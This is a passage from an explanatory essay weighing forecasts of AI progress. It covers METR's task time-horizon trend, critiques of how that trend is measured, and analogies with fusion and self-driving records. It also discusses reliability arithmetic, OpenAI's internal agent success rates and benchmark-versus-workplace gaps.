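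Errors that grow with task length would change the slope of the trend. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Those people would finish faster than a typical professional, so the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR reported. METR itself worries that it overestimated the length of long tasks, which would make true growth slower than reported.

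The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time more than that reanalysis suggests. Replacing and adding tasks in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 20%, twice the largest change that ErnestScribbler found. The doubling time is steady for a given set of tasks but less steady when the tasks change, and METR changed them again in November.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, asked whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal steps in difficulty. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both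 are tenfold increases. Their version was also better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting.

They don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, those scores almost exactly matched METR's points. This is good evidence that the chart tracks a real improvement on these tasks, not an artifact of how METR timed people.

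Extending the line is harder to justify. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to assume longer tasks will follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. If difficulty barely rises between a week and a month of work, a small improvement could let models complete tasks across that whole range, but if it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

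### Forecasts and outcomes

Enough time has passed to check the trend against newer models. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes in early 2025. A seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about 135 minutes nine months later. Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, roughly twice the prediction, although the interval around that estimate started at 110 minutes and so included the predicted value. Musk's self-driving forecasts erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred.

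In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

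Cotra made the clearest forecast on January 14, 2026, when she predicted the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would reach on METR-style software tasks by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but her median forecast was 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally. She was more persuaded by the model's results on the 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours. It had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours.

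If reports are right that AI can complete tasks a work week long, the task length so far is around 40 hours, at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. She was right that her January median had been too low, but she seems to have overcorrected. The measurement is uncertain enough that neither forecast has clearly failed.

*metr time horizons now 10x year* welcomed the January revision as a sign of AGI in about three years, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress, made up a sizable share of compute spending. The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't show a slowdown yet, but a trend fitted to several years of models would be slow to reflect a recent one.

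These results support the proponents' claim that the trend would continue. Anyone who extended METR's original line in March 2025 would have underestimated the length of tasks that later models could complete, though the record since then covers less than two years.

### From long tasks to AGI

A one-month horizon in software would not by itself be AGI, so proponents need a reason to think that longer horizons lead to it. Cotra considers one based on how work can be divided. Several people can hardly ever split a one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, but managers divide month-long projects all the time. She suspects that most big software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete a project of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it.

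Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. She also wonders whether the time horizon is still a meaningful measure for tasks that long. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring how long a task takes a whole team instead.

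The date also depends on what "consistently" means. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, a model would need a 50% horizon of around 800 hours to complete 80-hour tasks four times out of five. If the 50% horizon started at 40 hours in late 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 800 hours in early 2028. METR thinks its 80% horizon estimates are probably too low, which would make the date earlier. A manager who needed 99% reliability would have to wait longer.

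## The skeptics' case: trends can stop, or measure the wrong thing

Fusion and self-driving cars also had measured trends that looked exponential for years, even though proponents say such trends set AI apart. Skeptics conclude that a trend can stop before it reaches its goal, or continue while measuring the wrong thing.

### Earlier trends in fusion and self-driving

Fusion researchers track the triple product, which is the density of the hot fuel multiplied by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. A higher value usually means a machine is closer to getting more energy out of the fuel than it takes to heat it. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles the published results. The table shows some records set by tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that confine the fuel with magnetic fields.

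| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0×10¹⁶ | |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2×10¹⁸ | 11 months |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2×10²⁰ | 18 months |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1×10²⁰ | 3 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9×10²⁰ | 9 years |

The record rose almost 40,000-fold in 26 years, but by 2025 no tokamak had beaten it. Someone extrapolating in 1984 from the 1969 and 1984 records would have found a doubling time of 14 months and predicted a value of 7.4×10²¹ in about 1991. Wurzel and Hsu list that value as a projection for ITER in 2039.

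Self-driving cars had a trend too. California requires companies that test them to report disengagements, which occur when the car's software hands over control or a human driver takes it. Waymo drove about 1,200 miles per disengagement in its first report, for the period ending in November 2015, and about 30,000 in 2020, so the distance doubled roughly every 13 months. The figure fell to about 8,000 in 2021, when Waymo greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco. The number depends on where a company drives and what it counts as a disengagement, and nobody knew what value would be good enough for a taxi service.

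A measurable trend doesn't by itself set AI apart. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, one commenter defended AGI forecasts by asking whether fusion's roadmap had clear progress points or was "mostly unearned hope". Fusion did have clear progress points, but researchers stopped reaching new ones.

Proponents still have two good replies. First, Musk did not base his forecasts on the California data, to which Tesla contributed almost no miles. Second, fusion's doubling time had been getting longer since the 1970s, so its slowdown was visible long before 1995. The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete has instead been getting shorter.

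### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Many quantities grow along an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off at a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when y reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate is r × (1 − y/K). At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows at 99% of its initial rate, so its growth is almost exactly exponential. The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with an S-curve that starts at the same value and has a ceiling of 100.

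| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After three years the curves differ by about 6%, and METR's estimates are far too uncertain to show a gap that small. By the time the difference is obvious, the quantity is close to half its ceiling.

This shows that a good exponential fit is weak evidence about the distant future. It doesn't show that AI is near a ceiling, because a curve with a ceiling of 10,000 looks the same at the start. Someone could have made the same objection in 2020, and it wouldn't have helped predict the next six years. A time horizon has no obvious maximum, although the electricity, chips and money needed to extend it do.

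### Whether something will replace a fading trend

METR's November 2026 results showed no slowing on tasks that a program can check. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that growth might continue even if today's methods stop working. As commenters restated his argument, AI companies put most of their effort into scaling because it works. If scaling failed, they would all look for a new approach at once, with far more researchers and money than the field had before.

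On this view, a long exponential can be a series of S-curves, each starting before the last one levels off. The best example so far of a new curve is training models to reason by trial and error, which began to produce results with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

In fusion, a new method did carry the field past the point where tokamaks had stalled, but only after a long wait. In December 2022, almost 28 years after the tokamak record, the National Ignition Facility's lasers produced 1.5 times as much fusion energy as they delivered to the target. By April 2025 the ratio was 4.13. Alexander's argument implies that a replacement is likely, but not how soon it would be found.

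Some of his readers also doubted that the search would be quick. One cited the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model trained to imitate text cannot be turned into a continual learner, a system that keeps learning from experience as people do. If Byrnes is right, developers would have to start over with a different kind of training. Another reader replied that the obstacle is probably economic, because companies that replace their models every few months have little reason to let each one keep learning.

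AI may also help find the next method. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI would automate AI research sooner than he had thought. The speed-up at Anthropic had not run into a shortage of computing power, which he took as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He was more cautious about what happens after that, because a shortage could still slow progress and some better algorithms may only emerge in larger training runs, which need more chips however many AI researchers are at work.

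Funding also differs between the two fields. US fusion budgets fell, while spending on AI has kept rising. The falling budgets probably explain part of fusion's plateau, and so do changed goals. JET's campaigns in 2021 and 2023 aimed at longer pulses and preparing for ITER rather than a record triple product. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the doubling time had already lengthened between 1976 and 1984, a period that includes the years when US budgets were growing.

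### When the measure is not the goal

The triple product also shows how a good measure can stop tracking the goal. One experiment, MagLIF, exceeded 10²¹, roughly what a tokamak needs to break even, but its fuel was much too cool to break even. At the National Ignition Facility, the shots that released the most energy had lower triple products than an earlier shot, because the burning fuel blew itself apart sooner.

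Even a perfect measure of energy gain would leave out much of what a power plant needs. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call energy gain one of "three equally important axes" and warn against overemphasizing any of them. A plant must also be affordable and acceptable to the public. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products because they expect those designs to be more affordable and acceptable.

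The corresponding worry for AI is that models could keep improving on tests without becoming reliable or independent enough to do most human intellectual work.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, had a flawless ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he explained the long delay since then as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. The Tesla team got through two or three nines in his five years there.

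Reliability matters most in long tasks, because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This arithmetic, which skeptics often use, partly supports the proponents. Each extra nine of reliability lets an agent handle about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. If every nine takes equally long to achieve, task length grows exponentially, which is what METR found. A doubling time of 3.6 months means about one nine a year, whereas Tesla needed around two years for each.

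The harder question is how reliable an agent must be to do a given job. In this simple model, an agent that completes 40-hour tasks half the time could reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Real agents seem to do even worse. The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, but for Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth.

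An agent that can run tests and fix its own mistakes does better than the arithmetic suggests, because an error no longer ruins the task. Employers can also reorganize existing jobs, which developed around what people are good at. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, agrees that one weak step can limit a whole sequence, but expects businesses to build new sequences from steps that AI does well.

Patel also objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide, so moving AI into a new profession might be more like taking a robotaxi to a new city. He added that running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy doubted how much language models provide without further work, but granted that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

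He didn't accept that mistakes in software do little harm, though, because a bad line of code can expose millions of people's personal data. The stakes in much office work are somewhere in between, and many errors there do little harm as long as someone catches them. But catching them takes a person's time, which AGI is supposed to save.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI released estimates of how often coding agents finish the research tasks its staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The table also gives a rough time horizon for real work, calculated by applying METR's formula to these rates and treating each range of task lengths as a single task at its geometric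 midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These results give both sides some support. The implied 50% horizon is far below the roughly 40 hours reported for the best models on benchmarks, but it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% result is the least reliable, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data, and two success rates per month are too few to test whether the formula fits.

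OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would hide progress, or they may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

Performance also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the other 75% failures. That is too harsh, since the 75% would include any task that an agent finished after one hint from a person.

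OpenAI's researchers still find the agents useful. In a survey that posed a hypothetical trade-off, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents handled much of that work. An assistant can be this useful and still need supervision, so such figures are better evidence of usefulness than of AGI.

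### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the 80% time horizons they would be expected to reach on METR's tests. He then compared these with 80% horizons for real work, using OpenAI's November data and the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

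For matched models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the horizon of the best models on September 1, 2026, at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The matched ratios are the fairer test of the benchmarks because they don't compare one company's best model with another company's office work.

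If the gap stayed fixed at a factor of 33, real work would trail the benchmark by only about a year and a half, since 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If the gap keeps widening, extrapolating the benchmark gives the wrong rate of progress as well as the wrong starting point.

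Naam lists three objections from critics, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because he converted his benchmark horizons from another index and METR's own estimates become unreliable for the newest models. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is far ahead, because it has not published comparable data.

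The strongest objection is that some real requests may be impossible. METR selects tasks that can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent for something no one could deliver, such as making a bad idea work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon, however capable it is. Impossible requests lower the 50% horizon much less, so it is the better figure for comparing benchmarks with work. On the rough estimate from OpenAI's success rates, the 50% horizons for benchmarks and work still differ almost twentyfold.

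### Tasks that need judgment

The gap may come partly from the kind of task. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that much human work is less clearly defined and harder to verify than the tasks in METR's benchmark. Training by trial and error works best when a program can check the answer. This method has recently kept the trend going, but it may therefore help least with work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was good.

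In a June progress report, METR (2026) had already found signs of this. Agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks, but they did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary.

In November, METR added tests of judgment relevant to automating AI research. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

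METR did, however, rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be set below usefulness to METR's staff, since none of the designs was useful to them. The improvement is still evidence against the idea that models improve only where a program can check the answer.

But two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, so proponents don't yet have a trend to extrapolate for this part of the work. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.
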